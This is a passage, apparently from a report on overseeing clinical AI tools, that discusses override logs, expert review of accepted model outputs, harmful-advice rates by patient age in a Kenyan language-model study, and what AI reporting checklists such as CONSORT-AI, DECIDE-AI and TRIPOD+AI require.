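Real logs have this problem too. In the German study, the AI warned radiologists about 2,233 examinations that they had judged unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. Eisemann and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the rejections were correct, and plan to find out by following the women for two to three years. De Vries and colleagues also recorded how long readers took and why they rejected a flag, most often because the breast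 looked the same as in earlier images. An expert can check a reason like that. Time is harder to interpret, because readers spent under 30 seconds on most flags but found three of the 11 extra cancers in reviews that short.

A log may also count a poor decision as acceptance. In the Kenyan trial, experts examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert and considered its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, but the experts judged 716 of their decisions unjustified. Clinicians had therefore followed the advice fully or partly in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions, and a simple log of overrides would not have revealed a problem in those cases.

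Hospitals therefore need experts to review a random sample of outputs, especially those that clinicians accepted, because nobody otherwise has a reason to look at them again. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) did this for an earlier version of the Kenyan tool in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations and found harmful advice in 115. In 67 of these, the advice appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes, so clinicians kept it out in only 48 cases (42%). This is one of the few studies of ordinary care that provide anything like a correction rate by patient group.

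| Patient's age | Consultations reviewed | Harmful advice | Kept out of the final notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 350 | 24 | 8 (33%) |
| 5–17 | 225 | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| 18–39 | 730 | 56 | 31 (55%) |
| 40–59 | 150 | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| 60 and over | 14 | 0 | – |

The model gave harmful advice about equally often at most ages, but clinicians seem to have stopped it much less often for patients aged 40 to 59 than for younger adults. A simple test suggests that the differences between age groups are unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.02), but it treats all 115 cases as independent. With the design effect of 2 that the researchers allowed for when planning the review, the p-value rises to about 0.16. The pattern is a good reason to review more consultations with middle-aged patients, but it is not yet firm evidence of a difference between age groups.

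Such reviews depend heavily on who the reviewers are. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 cases with a major safety concern. A later audit found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement, and that in most the model had endorsed or overlooked a mistake already in the clinician's notes. At least two experts should therefore judge each output, ideally without knowing what the clinician decided. To distinguish an error rate of 2% among accepted outputs from one of 4%, they would have to review about 1,140 accepted outputs in each group. They can compare only groups that someone has recorded, so they could miss a weakness like the one Bissoto and colleagues found in a cluster of heavy men.

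Handler (2025) reports in *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* that Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, has warned that no American health system can validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. A network of 16 Kenyan clinics managed a serious review with help from outside researchers, so the obstacle can't be purely technical. Handler also reports that hospitals and developers have little incentive to evaluate algorithms rigorously or share the results.

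### What reporting guidelines require

Medical journals expect researchers to follow checklists when they report a study, and several of these checklists now cover AI. Under CONSORT-AI, the 2020 extension of the standard checklist for randomised trials, researchers should explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions and what expertise its users needed. They should also describe any analysis of the AI's errors, or justify not doing one. The main CONSORT checklist covers subgroup analyses only if researchers choose to do them.

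DECIDE-AI is for small, early studies in real care. It calls on researchers to report how far users agreed with the system and why they departed from its recommendations. TRIPOD+AI, for prediction models, calls for accuracy figures with confidence intervals in key patient groups, but these figures measure the model's performance without a clinician. None of the three requires a correction rate or a false override rate for each patient group.

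The Kenyan trial followed the CONSORT-AI checklist, and its report describes the software, the alerts and the expert panel in detail. The report gives clinicians' responses to red alerts only for all patients combined, which the checklist allows.
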